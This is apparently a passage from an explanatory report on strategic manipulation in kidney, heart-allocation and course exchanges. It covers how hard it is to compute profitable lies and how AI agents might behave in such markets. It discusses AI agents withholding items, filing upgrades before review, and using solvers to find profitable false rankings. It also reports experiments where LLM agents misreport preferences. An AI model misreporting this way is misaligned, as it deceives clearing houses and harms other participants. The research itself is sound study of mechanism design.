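K prefers the block cycle, which gives it four transplants instead of three, while L prefers the alternating cycle, which gives it three instead of two. Both countries can handle either cycle. But K can rule out the alternating cycle by claiming that a cycle may enter the country only once, and L can rule out the block cycle by claiming that it can't do two transplants in a row.

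Suppose a rule always carries out one of the cycles if it can. If the rule might pick the alternating cycle when both countries are honest, K gains by lying. So a strategyproof rule would have to pick the block cycle whenever both are honest. But then L gains by lying, because its lie leaves only the alternating cycle available. So no strategyproof rule can always arrange a trade when one is possible.

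Unlike the result from the seven pairs, this one covers rules that do not try to maximize transplants. The harm can also be worse, because if K and L both lie, they rule out both cycles and the total falls from six transplants to zero.

This kind of lie is mostly a concern for the future. Current international programmes keep their cycles so short that such limits hardly matter, and Colley and colleagues were thinking of larger schemes, such as a proposed pan-European programme. Digital exchanges could have long cycles from the start. An agent that manages computing jobs or deliveries could understate how many it can handle at once, and a clearing house might not be able to tell.

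### Which AI agents resemble a hospital?

None of these studies involved AI agents, so applying their results to AI is an inference. Ashlagi and colleagues note that their model also fits other settings where several agents each have private information about their clients and the trades those clients could make. If payment is allowed, a clearing house might be able to pay an agent for bringing in its most popular items.

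The closest parallel would be a company whose agent manages many users' goods. For example, a company might arrange holiday-home swaps for 5,000 members and also have the option of sending their requests to a clearing house it shares with rival companies. If two members want each other's homes, the agent can arrange that swap at once and report only the members it can't match. If the company measures success by how many of its own members get a swap, it has the same incentive to do this as a hospital.

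The agent could withhold items without intending to deceive, because searching its own members first may be quicker and might earn the company a larger fee. Hospitals also have ordinary reasons to withhold pairs. Ashlagi and Roth mention incompatible testing standards, paperwork and the difficulty of recovering the cost of testing a donor whose kidney goes to another hospital's patient. Software could reduce some of these obstacles, but the incentive to withhold in the seven-pair example would remain even if reporting took no money or effort.

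An agent that manages machine time for many departments within a single firm would be in a similar position if the departments often want each other's slots. It could swap those slots internally and send the clearing house only the ones that are hard to match.

Large companies might be especially hard to persuade to report all their items. Toulis and Parkes found that when hospitals pool their pairs for two-way swaps, the expected number of extra transplants grows only with the square root of the number of pairs each hospital has. Hospitals with four times as many pairs get about twice as many extra transplants, or half as many per pair. If other goods follow a similar pattern, the companies with the most users would gain the least per user from reporting everything.

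The company's interests could also differ from its users' interests. An agent that tries to complete as many swaps as possible might give up one member's swap to make two others possible. A rule that is individually rational for the company would not protect that member.

A personal agent with one item to trade can't make swaps in-house as a hospital can, because it has no second item. Thousands of these agents can't act together like a hospital just because they run on the same model; their provider would have to coordinate them.

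An agent that sells a shop's stock may control thousands of items, but it has no in-house trades to make because the shop does not want any of them for itself. Its incentives are closer to Ana's, since it might get the same goods while offering fewer items, and so keep more stock. Yi's result therefore applies to this agent better than the hospital examples do.

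## What manipulation has been seen in organ exchange and similar systems?

US hospitals arrange most kidney exchanges in-house, heart doctors changed their patients' treatments when a new rule based transplant priority on treatment, and business students have submitted false rankings to get better courses. Researchers could compare the students' rankings with their true preferences, but in the organ cases they had to infer motives from results.

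### Kidney pairs that stay in one hospital

Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019), in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange*, combined records of every US kidney transplant from January 2008 to early December 2014 with those of the three largest national clearing houses. In 62% of the exchange transplants, the patient and donor were at the same hospital and none of the three clearing houses had arranged the match.

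In-house exchange does no harm if the hospital puts its donors to the best use. Agarwal and colleagues therefore checked how often type O donors' kidneys went to patients with other blood types, since type O patients can only use type O kidneys. The largest clearing house, the National Kidney Registry, used 6.5% of its type O donors this way, compared with 22.8% for hospitals matching in-house. Such a transplant can be sensible if the patient's immune system would reject almost any other donor. These patients received about half of such transplants at the Registry but almost none of the in-house ones. If the hospitals had used type O donors as efficiently as the Registry did, about 250 more patients would have received kidneys over the seven years.

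To estimate the total loss, Agarwal and colleagues used the Registry's records to simulate how many transplants a pool of any given size would produce. At its own size, the Registry produced 0.51 transplants per donor. The median hospital, with an estimated nine donors a year, produced 0.16, and the largest in-house programme, with 109, produced 0.42. If every exchange had been as productive as the Registry's, the country would have had about 500 more transplants a year than the actual 800. But the researchers had to guess how many pairs each hospital had, and some hospitals also used a clearing house, so they gave a cautious estimate of 240 extra transplants a year.

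### Strategy, cost and habit

Some of this loss probably comes from hospitals deliberately withholding pairs. The Registry found transplants for only about 80% of easy-to-match pairs, so a hospital that could swap two of them in-house gained by doing so. Reporting both to the Registry would have made almost three extra transplants possible across the whole pool. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a survey in which many transplant coordinators described weighing whether to submit particular pairs.

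The evidence from patients is weaker. Those who received kidneys through the Registry were tissue-incompatible with 35% of donors on average, compared with 18% for those matched in-house. Hospitals that kept their easy-to-match pairs would produce this difference, but so would honest hospitals with small pools, because easy patients are the ones a small pool can match. The Registry also wasn't obviously short of easy pairs. About 14% of its pairs offered a blood type in greater demand than the one they needed, slightly more than the 11% that Toulis and Parkes estimated for a typical pool. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't test directly whether hospitals kept their easy pairs, because they had no list of all the pairs each hospital had.

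They compared several explanations of what hospitals want. Hospitals that cared equally about all patients would not waste type O kidneys, while hospitals that cared only about their own patients would withhold the easy-to-match pairs. Among hospitals that used the Registry, the larger ones' behavior fits the second explanation, because they arranged more of their exchanges in-house than smaller ones did. But only 41% of the hospitals that carried out exchanges used the Registry, and small hospitals were the least likely to use it, even though they had the least chance of finding a match in-house.

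Cost is a more likely reason for small hospitals to stay out. The Registry charged about $10,000 a year and $4,000 per transplant, and hospitals also had to pay for testing and staff time. These sums are small compared with the value of a transplant to society, which the study estimates at more than $1 million, but a hospital's revenue from a transplant is only $100,000 to $160,000. But cost cannot explain why large hospitals behaved so differently from each other. Of the five largest, one never used the Registry, one hardly used it, one used it for just over half of its exchanges and two used it for more than three quarters. Habit may be part of the reason, since some hospitals search for matches with optimisation software and others do it by hand.

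Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how much of the loss occurs because clearing houses do not reward hospitals enough for reporting easy pairs. The estimate depends on how strongly hospitals would respond to better rewards, which they could not determine from the data. If a 1% increase in rewards led to between 2% and 6% more submissions, poor rewards would account for 55 to 120 lost transplants a year, at most half of the cautious estimate of 240 in total. The rest would come from costs, inattention and other reasons for hospitals to undervalue exchange. AI agents might find more of the in-house swaps that hospitals now miss.

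### Heart patients and the 2018 priority rule

Hearts from deceased donors go to patients in a queue, not through exchange cycles, but a patient's place in the queue depends on what the hospital reports. In October 2018 the United States replaced its three priority levels for hearts with six. Patients on a balloon pump, a temporary device in the main artery that helps a weak heart, could qualify for status 2, the second-highest level. Stable patients with a long-term implanted pump went to status 4. A doctor's choice of device could therefore decide which patient got the next heart.

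Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) call this the "device game" in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*. A doctor can do this without misreporting anything, because actually giving the patient a balloon pump changes what the rule measures. This can hurt the patient, since the pumps can cause bleeding and reduce blood flow to other organs.

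Anagnostides and colleagues describe this manipulation as rampant, noting that the share of patients who had a balloon pump before their transplant rose from 7.0% to 24.9% after the rule changed. However, James and Smith (2024) note in *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* that this figure comes from a study of people who received hearts. The new rule moved patients with pumps up the queue, so their share of transplants would have risen even if doctors had treated everyone as before.

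Changes in who joined the waiting list are better evidence. *Practice Changes at U.S. Transplant Centers* (Parker, Chung and colleagues, 2020) compared 1,567 patients listed after the change with 1,606 listed in the same months a year earlier, with the earlier group reclassified under the new rule. The share with balloon pumps rose by only four percentage points, but the share at status 2 was 14 points higher than expected, partly because hospitals requested many more exceptions to the standard criteria.

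*Use of Temporary Mechanical Circulatory Support for Management of Cardiogenic Shock* (2020) provides the clearest comparison. It covers 384 admissions of patients whose failing hearts could not pump enough blood, at 14 intensive care units in the United States and Canada. At US transplant centres, the share given temporary devices to support circulation rose from 25.4% to 42.6% after the rule changed. At the other units, where doctors had no such reason to change treatment, it stayed at about 24%. A general shift in medical opinion would probably have affected both groups. The sample is small, but the result is hard to explain without the new rule.

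The practice was also widespread. *Between-center variation in high-priority listing status under the new heart allocation policy* (Ran, Chung and colleagues, 2021) found that 91 of 96 centres listed more patients at high priority than expected from their earlier practice. The unexpected increase ranged from 4.8% to 50.4%.

None of this proves that doctors put pumps in patients who didn't need them. James and Smith report that patients with balloon pumps had similar characteristics before and after the change, which eased concerns about gaming. Anagnostides and colleagues acknowledge that some doctors may be correcting a crude rule that underrates a very sick patient. But James and Smith also describe a later study in which status 2 patients with balloon pumps fared about as well on the waiting list as status 3 patients on high doses of heart drugs. For such patients, choosing a pump over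 drugs could bring higher priority without greater medical need.

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which oversees US organ allocation, responded with a stricter test. Its proposal, *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (2023), would normally require doctors to show that drugs had failed before a balloon pump could qualify a patient for status 2. OPTN's board approved the change in December 2023, five years after the new levels took effect.

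### Upgrades that take effect before anyone checks them

A hospital can also request a higher status for a patient who does not meet the standard criteria. The patient moves up the queue at once, and a regional board reviews the request afterwards. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *High Rate of Transplantation Prior to Review of Status Exception Requests*, studied 8,269 patients for whom hospitals made such requests between October 2018 and December 2023. The boards approved 96.9% of the requests. A quarter of the patients received a heart before the board got the paperwork.

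The boards later rejected requests from 115 of those patients. Ahn and colleagues estimate that these patients had moved ahead of 7,381 others, 117 of whom died or became too ill for a transplant within six weeks. Some of the 117 might have died anyway, since the 115 hearts could not have saved everyone passed over.

A high approval rate could mean that boards are lenient or that most requests are sound. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* offers some support for the second explanation. At the two highest levels, patients with exceptions died less often while waiting than patients who met the standard criteria, but much more often than patients at lower levels, so their higher status was roughly right. The timing of heart reviews is harder to defend, because a national board has reviewed non-standard liver requests in advance since 2019, and Ahn and colleagues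 report that approval rates fell without any effect on deaths among waiting patients.

### When the organisation running the queue skips it

Regional organisations that collect organs from deceased donors may skip the queue if an organ might otherwise go to waste. Since 2021, federal regulators have monitored more closely how many organs these organisations waste. Anagnostides and colleagues report that out-of-turn placements of kidneys rose from 2% in 2020 to 18% in 2023. The number of discarded organs rose too, which casts doubt on the claim that skipping the queue was saving organs. After federal officials began scrutinising the practice in 2025, the out-of-turn rate fell to 9% by early 2026, from 20% in 2024.

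Performance ratings may also affect which patients stay on a waiting list. A US heart centre's rating suffers if a patient dies while waiting, so the centre has a reason to remove patients who are deteriorating. Between 2010 and 2024, about 20% of heart candidates left the list without a transplant or a recorded death. Centres described more than a third of these candidates as too sick, and for nearly a third they gave the reason only as "other". The records cannot show how many of these removals were strategic.

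### Course rankings at Harvard Business School

Harvard Business School used a draft to assign courses. Students submitted rankings, and a computer went through the students in a random order, giving each one their highest-ranked course that still had room. It reversed the order after each round until timetables were full.

Students can gain under this rule by lying about their preferences. Suppose a student likes a seminar best and a finance course second, and the finance course will fill up in the first round while the seminar will still have places in the second. A student who ranks them honestly gets the seminar in the first round and misses the finance course, but one who ranks the finance course first gets both.

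*The Multi-unit Assignment Problem* (Budish and Cantillon, 2012) compared the course rankings students submitted with their true preferences. Students manipulated the course draft, and this made them worse off overall. But they still did better than they would have under a strategyproof lottery in which each student, in turn, chose a whole timetable. In that lottery, a student with an early turn may fill their last slot with a course they hardly care about, taking a place that someone else badly wanted.

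### Would AI agents do the same?

In the organ cases, most of the manipulation came from organisations that take part repeatedly. Almost every heart centre changed its listings, but only about 2% of heart patients registered at more than one centre, which is allowed and can improve their chances. Part of the reason for the difference is that a second registration involves travel and another medical evaluation. Any comparison with AI agents is again an inference.

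However, participants don't need long experience to manipulate a system. Business students take part in course allocation only briefly, but they can often guess which courses will fill up. An AI agent could give a first-time participant much better information if its provider let it learn from thousands of earlier users' trades.

| Observed behaviour | Would an AI agent have the same incentive? | Would it have the same information? | Would it face the same penalties? |
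|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals match easy pairs in-house | Yes, if it manages many users' items and its operator rewards it for their trades | Probably better, since it can search its own pool quickly | Yes: US hospitals face none, and an agent would face none unless a contract required full reporting |
| Doctors choose a treatment that raises priority | Yes, if priority depends on something the agent can change | Yes, if the criteria are public | Probably weaker, since no patient is at risk |
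| Hospitals request upgrades that take effect before review | Yes, and it could file many more requests | Yes, if it can see which requests succeed | Possibly stronger, since a clearing house could delay or reverse a digital trade |
| Organ collectors skip the queue | Yes, if it runs the clearing and its operator judges it on completed trades | Yes, since it sees every report | Only if someone outside checks its decisions |
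| Students rank popular courses first | Yes, under any rule that rewards this lie | Probably better, if it has records of past demand | Yes: a false ranking is hard to prove in either case |

Penalties also depend on detection, which may be harder in markets for ordinary goods. US hospitals must report every transplant, including those they arrange themselves, to a national registry, so researchers were able to study in-house kidney exchanges. No comparable registry covers private swaps of books or machine time.

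## Does the difficulty of the computation prevent manipulation?

The difficulty of the computation probably does not prevent most participants from manipulating the exchange. A participant with only a few items can try every lie, and one with many items can gain from a crude lie that isn't the best available. Finding the best lie can be extremely hard, and some researchers hope that people will report honestly if a profitable lie is too hard to compute. The clearing house also has a hard computation, because it must find the best cycle packing.

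### Finding the best cycle packing

Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Abraham, Blum and Sandholm (2007) explain in *Clearing Algorithms for Barter Exchange Markets* that clearing is easy with a cycle cap of two or with no cap.

When cycles are capped at two participants, the clearing house only has to pick as many swaps as possible without using anyone twice, and an algorithm from the 1960s does this quickly. Without a cap, it can assign each participant a different item, either one they want or their own. Anyone who gives up an item receives another, so the trades always form cycles.

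That method fails with a cap of three or more, because some of the cycles may be too long. Abraham and colleagues proved that clearing is then NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose proposed solutions can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Their proof starts from a puzzle already known to be hard, which is to choose trios from a permitted list so that everybody is in exactly one. They turned each trio into a small group of traders, arranged so that short cycles can include every trader only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast clearing program would therefore solve the puzzle quickly too.

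Kidney programmes still find the best packing, using the optimization described at the start, which has one yes-or-no variable for each cycle. This becomes difficult when there are too many cycles. In simulations by Abraham and colleagues, a pool of 5,000 patients could have more than 400 million cycles of two or three pairs, and a standard commercial solver ran out of memory on every pool of 1,000.

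Their own program starts with a small selection of cycles and solves a relaxed problem that allows part of a cycle to go ahead. The solution gives each pair a value, roughly the number of transplants the plan would lose without that pair. A missing cycle can improve the plan only if it produces more transplants than the sum of its pairs' values. The program adds such cycles and solves again until none are left, then looks for a plan made of whole cycles.

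For example, suppose four pairs are in a line and each can swap only with its neighbours. The program starts with only the swap between pairs 2 and 3, so it gives those pairs a price of one each and the others a price of zero. A swap between pairs 1 and 2 would produce two transplants at a combined price of one, so the program adds it, and it adds the swap between pairs 3 and 4 for the same reason. It now has a plan with four transplants and a price of one for every pair. The swap between pairs 2 and 3 would produce two transplants at a combined price of two, so it cannot improve the plan.

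The program also computes the best plan without a cap, which is easier. In kidney pools, a cap of three almost never reduces the total, so the search can usually stop as soon as it finds a capped plan that matches the uncapped total. With these shortcuts, Abraham and colleagues found the best plan for 10,000 pairs on a desktop computer with one gigabyte of memory. A US kidney exchange adopted the program in December 2006 and ran it every two weeks. The same research group's algorithms later made the transplant plans for the nationwide exchange run by the United Network for Organ Sharing, according to *Fast Optimal Clearing of Capped-Chain Barter Exchanges* (Plaut et al., 2016).

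Other goods may be harder to clear. Abraham and colleagues warn that short cycles do not always suffice in barter generally, so a market for books or machine time might lose the shortcut that compares capped and uncapped plans. But a large market might need only two-way swaps. In the simulated kidney pools, swaps served an average of 40 patients out of 100, and cycles of any length served 53. With 10,000 patients, the difference was only about 2%.

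### Choosing which pairs to hide

Choosing which pairs to withhold is a harder problem for a hospital than the one the clearing house solves. Smeulders, Blom and Spieksma (2022), in *Identifying optimal strategies in kidney exchange games is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete*, studied a hospital that knows every pair in the pool and every compatibility. The hospital hides some of its own pairs and matches them in-house where it can. The clearing house then picks a packing with the most transplants from the pairs it can see. If several packings tie, the hospital assumes it will get the one worst for its own patients.

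The hospital wants to know whether there is a set of pairs it can hide such that, for every packing the clearing house might then choose, at least a certain number of its patients get kidneys. Questions of this form, "there is" followed by "for every", belong to the class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p"). A problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it is in the class and at least as hard as every other problem in it. Solutions to NP problems are quick to check, but checking a proposed set of hidden pairs means solving the clearing problem, which is NP-hard.

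Smeulders and colleagues proved that the hospital's problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for every cap of three or more. The whole problem therefore probably has no compact integer program that the hospital could give to a standard solver.

When cycles are capped at two pairs, the problem is easy, and a hospital never needs to hide a pair that it can't match in-house. With a cap of three, hiding such a pair can get the hospital more transplants. Suppose a hospital has pairs P, Q and R, none of which it can match in-house, and other hospitals have pairs X and Y. Q, X and Y can form one three-way cycle, and P, R and X can form another. Both include X, so only one can go ahead, and the clearing house may choose the first, which gives the hospital only one transplant. If the hospital hides Q, only the second cycle is possible, and two of its patients get kidneys.

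Smeulders and colleagues suggest that their result may reduce the need for strategyproof rules, since hospitals will struggle to find their best strategy. This seems too optimistic for small hospitals. A hospital with n pairs has 2ⁿ possible sets to hide. Even if the median US hospital had all nine of its yearly donors in the pool at once, it would have only 512 sets to compare. At ten seconds each, the search would take less than an hour and a half.

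The 109 donors in the largest in-house programme would form more than 10³² sets, too many for any computer to try. But a large hospital does not need the best set. It can hide the pairs it can match in-house, or reject parts of the finished plan, as in the simulations by Blom and colleagues.

A lack of information may protect the exchange better than computational difficulty does. Smeulders and colleagues assume that a hospital can see the whole pool, but a real hospital usually doesn't know what the others will report. An AI provider with records of many past exchanges could guess those reports much more accurately.

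### Rejecting part of a finished plan

A hospital that waits to see the plan no longer has to guess what it will be. In *An ETH-Tight FPT Algorithm for Rejection-Proof Set Packing*, Jansen, Lamme and Verhaegh (2025) studied how hard it is for a clearing house to find a plan that no hospital would want to change in this way. They introduced c, the largest number of proposed cycles that one hospital may reject.

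If c is unlimited and the cycle cap is at least three, finding a good plan that nobody rejects is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even with only two hospitals. If c is fixed, the problem becomes NP-complete, because anyone can quickly check whether a hospital would reject a given plan. In a plan with 30 cycles, for example, there are 30 ways to reject one cycle and 435 ways to reject two. The hospital can check whether any of these 465 options makes room for better in-house cycles.

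A manipulator can use the same quick check to find a profitable rejection. The clearing house has the harder task of designing a plan in which no such check finds one. An AI agent that manages machine time could probably run the check within seconds of receiving an offer.

### Searching for a false ranking

Fujita and colleagues designed augmented TTC, which is not strategyproof, to rely on computational difficulty. They proved that finding a profitable false ranking is NP-hard and reasoned that people with limited computing power would not bother to lie. They acknowledged earlier criticism that hardness is not always enough to prevent manipulation.

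Phan and Purcell (2018), in *On the parameterized complexity of manipulating Top Trading Cycles*, showed how weak the barrier is for someone with few items. The NP-hardness proof needs a participant whose holdings grow along with the market. Phan and Purcell instead fixed the number of items that the liar owns, k, and gave an algorithm that finds a profitable lie in polynomial time whenever one exists:

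1. List every set of k items that the liar would prefer to their own, starting with the best.
2. For each set, write a false ranking with those k items at the top, and try them in every possible order.
3. Run TTC on each false ranking, using everyone else's reports, and stop when the liar receives the whole set.

The search can ignore all other rankings. If a lie gets the liar a particular set of items, then moving those items to the top, in the same order, gets the same set. The order of the items below them doesn't matter, because the liar has nothing left to trade by then.

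In a market with 100 items, someone with two items has at most 100 × 99 rankings to try. The times below are based on an assumed thousandth of a second per run of TTC.

| Items owned by the liar | Rankings to try, at most | Time on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9,900 | 10 seconds |
| 3 | 970,200 | 16 minutes |
| 5 | about 9 billion | 105 days |
| 10 | about 6 × 10¹⁹ | 2 billion years |

An agent that rented 1,000 processors could finish the search for five items in about two and a half hours, but ten items would still take too long with this method.

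Phan and Purcell also have a result that favours TTC. They proved that the problem is W[1]-hard in k, the number of items owned, which makes it very unlikely that any algorithm can keep k out of the exponent of n, the market's size. For someone with 20 items in a market of 1,000, an algorithm that needed 2ᵏ × n steps would take about a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds, while one that needed nᵏ steps would take 10⁶⁰.

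A person might never think of some of these lies. In one of their examples, restated here with everyday goods, a trader with three items wants a camera and a telescope. If she is honest, she gets only the camera. The telescope's owner would accept a violin, and the violin's owner would accept one of the trader's items but prefers a certain cello. The cello's owner wants another of the trader's items, but that item goes to someone else in the cycle that brings the trader the camera, so the cello's owner and the violin's owner swap with each other.

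The trader does better by claiming to like the cello best, although she doesn't want it. She gets the cello in exchange for the item its owner wanted, then trades another item for the camera. The violin's owner can no longer get the cello and so accepts the trader's last item. The violin goes to the telescope's owner, and the trader gets the telescope. A program that tries every ranking would find this lie as easily as any other.

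### Why hard problems can still have easy lies

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. Unless P equals NP, no fast algorithm solves an NP-hard problem for every market, but a program may still solve it for nearly all the markets that occur. Kidney exchange programmes, for example, have routinely solved an NP-hard clearing problem for two decades.

Colley and colleagues found the same gap in international exchange. They identified every combination of cycle caps and national limits that makes clearing easy, and these fall into seven groups. Every other combination is NP-hard, usually even with just two countries. For instance, clearing is easy if two countries set no limits, but NP-hard if one of them caps its domestic cycles at two. A country that can't compute the plan can't reliably predict how a lie would change it. Yet Colley and colleagues concede that programs can clear pools of realistic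 size within seconds or minutes, and they warn against underestimating manipulation.

A manipulator also needs only one lie that works, and no hardness theorem rules out lies that are easy to find. Country H gained by claiming that it could not take part in international cycles. To find that lie, it only had to notice that it would get two transplants at home and one abroad.

Researchers have used computers to find profitable lies in a related market, the assignment of university courses. Some universities give students nearly equal budgets of artificial money and compute prices at which the courses roughly fill up. In theory, students gain almost nothing by lying if the market is large. In 2023, Eric Budish and four co-authors reported a much faster algorithm for computing the prices, which let them test false reports against real students' preferences. They found that some surprisingly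 simple lies were profitable, then strengthened the rule, which greatly reduced the opportunities for lying. Students do not own the courses beforehand, so this is only indirect evidence about exchange cycles. But it shows that an automated search can find lies that people relying on a theorem about large markets would overlook.

AI agents would probably weaken the barrier further. Fujita and colleagues assumed that participants have limited computing power, which is reasonable for someone filling in a form. An agent that can write and run code could compute the effect of a lie with the same solver the clearing house uses, rather than reasoning it out in words. A provider could also build one tool to search for useful lies and give it to every customer. The agent would still need good information about other people's reports, and for cheap goods the search might cost more than the agent would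 gain by lying.

### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

Some hardness results rested on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was found to be false in October 2026. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, which asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. The hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time, meaning each extra variable multiplies the work by at least some fixed factor greater than one.

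The AI company OpenAI announced a refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on 26 October. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another, found by an internal Claude model and checked in the proof language Lean. The algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any exponential function, and it also counts the solutions.

As Szeider points out in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis has therefore lost its support. One of these bounds concerns c, the limit on how many cycles a hospital may reject. For c = 1, Jansen and colleagues gave an algorithm that finds a plan nobody rejects in roughly 3ⁿ steps for n pairs. For c = 2 or more, they proved that if the hypothesis is true, the number of steps must grow faster than any fixed number raised to the power n. They concluded that allowing a second rejection makes the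 problem strictly harder. Their algorithms still work, but their proof no longer establishes this conclusion, although it may still be true.

*Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the refutation does not show that P equals NP. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still much slower than polynomial. Clearing with a cap of three or more is therefore still NP-hard, as is finding a profitable lie under augmented TTC, and choosing which pairs to hide is still Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The W[1]-hardness of lying under TTC matters only if a separate assumption is true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that assumption, so refuting the hypothesis removes one argument for the assumption but does not disprove it.

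Nobody can yet use the new methods to lie or to clear markets faster. Szeider calculated that even the better version of OpenAI's algorithm amounts to an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits in a computer. Opportunities for manipulation come instead from ordinary solvers and small holdings, which were available long before October 2026.

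### Can an approximate solver create new lies?

If a market is too large to clear exactly, the clearing house may use a shortcut that finds a good packing but not always the best. Agents can then gain from lies that would not help them under an exact solver.

Suppose each participant brings one item and cares only about getting something acceptable in return. The clearing house ranks all possible packings in a fixed order, with those that complete more trades first, and carries out the highest-ranked one that the reports allow. Someone who is left out cannot gain by rejecting more items, because the chosen packing doesn't involve them and so is still available, and the lie adds no new packings. Falsely accepting more items doesn't help either, because any packing this adds would give them something they don't want. The exact rule is therefore strategyproof for these participants, whatever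 the cap.

Suppose the clearing house uses a shortcut. It counts each participant's possible partners once, at the start, and then serves those with the fewest first, since they are the hardest to place. It breaks ties using a fixed list.

Five participants, numbered 1 to 5, are in a line, and each can swap only with a neighbour. If everyone is honest, 1 and 5 have one possible partner each and the others have two, so 1 swaps with 2, 5 swaps with 4, and 3 gets nothing. If 3 falsely rejects the item that 4 owns, 3 also has only one possible partner and wins the tie because 3 is at the top of the list. Participant 3 then swaps with 2, 5 still swaps with 4, and 1 gets nothing.

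The shortcut found the maximum number of swaps, two, in both cases, so checking the number of completed trades would not have revealed the problem. A clearing house that wants honest reports would have to test the program it runs, because a proof about the exact rule does not cover the shortcut. TTC does not have this problem because it runs in polynomial time and needs no shortcut.

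## Do AI agents report truthfully when honesty is their best strategy?

AI agents usually report truthfully when honesty is their best strategy, but they have done so less reliably under top trading cycles (TTC) than under simpler strategyproof rules. They often lie when a rule rewards lying. The evidence comes from auctions and from matching people with schools or jobs, so any conclusion about exchange cycles is an inference.

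### Five rules and two models

In the experiment by Hoshino and colleagues, five AI agents competed for one place at each of five schools. In other versions, they sought jobs or nursery places. Each agent received a true ranking of the schools but could submit a different one, and each school had its own order of priority for the applicants. Every agent knew the rule, everyone's true ranking and all the priorities. The experiment shared this information to make lying as easy as possible, because a rule that works under those conditions should work elsewhere.

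The agents ran on GPT-5.2, with its reasoning mode switched off, or on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hoshino and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, rule, story and set of preferences. They tested five rules:

- **Random serial dictatorship** is the lottery for turns described earlier.
- **Deferred acceptance** has everyone apply to their first choice, lets each school provisionally hold the applicant with the highest priority, and sends rejected applicants to their next choice until the rejections stop.
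- **Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance (EADA)** looks for applicants who held a place for a while, kept someone else out and then lost it, deletes that school from their lists, and runs deferred acceptance again.
- **The Boston rule** makes every acceptance final at once, so someone whose first choice rejects them may find their second choice already full.
- **TTC** has each applicant point to their favourite school and each school point to its highest-priority applicant, and everyone in a resulting cycle gets the school they pointed to.

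Applicants can't gain by lying under random serial dictatorship, deferred acceptance or TTC. Under the Boston rule and EADA, some lies pay.

### How often the agents told the truth

The truth-telling rate is the share of applicants whose submitted ranking matches their true one. The figures for people come from earlier laboratory experiments that Hoshino and colleagues reviewed.

| Rule | Strategyproof? | AI agents | People |
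|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | Mostly near 100% | About 30–72% |
| TTC | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini, higher for GPT-5.2 | 56–96% |
| EADA | No | 87% in two markets | About 70% in the same markets |
| Boston | No | By far the lowest of the five | Many lie |

The best comparison with people comes from two markets that Hoshino and colleagues took from a 2024 experiment with human subjects. In those markets, 95% of the agents told the truth under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55% of the people. Theory predicts more honesty under deferred acceptance than under EADA, because only deferred acceptance is strategyproof. The agents behaved as predicted, but the people were more honest under EADA.

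This comparison is somewhat uncertain because the deferred acceptance prompt in the study's appendix also contains the extra phase that belongs to EADA. This is probably a copying error, since agents given identical instructions would be unlikely to be so consistently more honest under one rule than the other. If it is not an error, the 95% figure does not describe ordinary deferred acceptance.

TTC is the exception among the strategyproof rules. Gemini lied more often under TTC than under EADA, while GPT-5.2 lied more often under EADA. People's truth-telling rates under TTC were 87% to 96% in one experiment and 56% to 72% in another, so Gemini had no clear advantage over them.

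Even a moderate rate of lying can spoil many results. If each of five agents independently tells the truth 80% of the time, all five are honest in only about a third of trials. In some of the job markets, fewer than half of the TTC results were efficient for the applicants.

Some of the agents that lied must have ended up worse off, because TTC is group strategyproof. Lies that don't change any liar's place don't change anyone else's either, so whenever lies changed the result, at least one liar got a worse place than it would have if all the agents had been honest.

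GPT-5.2 also lied more often when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, even though the preferences and rules were the same.

### The same lie under different rules

Hoshino and colleagues also checked whether lying helped the agents. Under the Boston rule, agents that lied usually got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest. Under EADA, lying often left agents worse off, even in markets where an agent could have gained by lying. The comparison is imperfect because another agent's lie could explain part of any gain or loss.

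One market from the experiment shows why the two rules differ. It has five applicants, A to E, and five schools, 1 to 5. A, C and D like school 2 best, B likes school 1 best, and E likes school 3 best. D's full ranking is 2, 3, 1, 5, 4.

Under the Boston rule, if everyone is honest, school 2 takes C, and B and E also get their first choices. That leaves schools 4 and 5 for A and D. A has priority at school 5, so D ends up at school 4, its last choice. D could have avoided this by ranking school 3 first, because school 3 gives D priority over E. The table shows what that lie does under each rule if the others are honest.

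| Rule | D is honest | D ranks school 3 first |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | Last choice | Second choice |
| Deferred acceptance | Third choice | Third choice |
| EADA | Second choice | Second choice |
| TTC | Last choice | Last choice |

D's lie is easy to find and works only under the Boston rule. A less obvious lie works under EADA. E's true ranking is 3, 4, 1, 5, 2, and E gets its second choice if it reports honestly. If E swaps its second and third choices, it gets its first choice, and D drops from its second choice to its last. The swap works because it changes which places EADA cancels. Under ordinary deferred acceptance, the same swap would give E its third choice instead of its second.

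An agent that reasons briefly in words is unlikely to find E's lie and may well try a different lie that does harm. Hoshino and colleagues could not tell whether their agents misunderstood EADA or were trying too hard to manipulate it.

TTC gives D its last choice even if D is honest. D has top priority only at school 4, so it has nothing to trade that another agent ends up needing. An agent that foresees this may try the lie that works under the Boston rule, although no ranking could get D a better place under TTC.

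### Bargaining instead of submitting rankings

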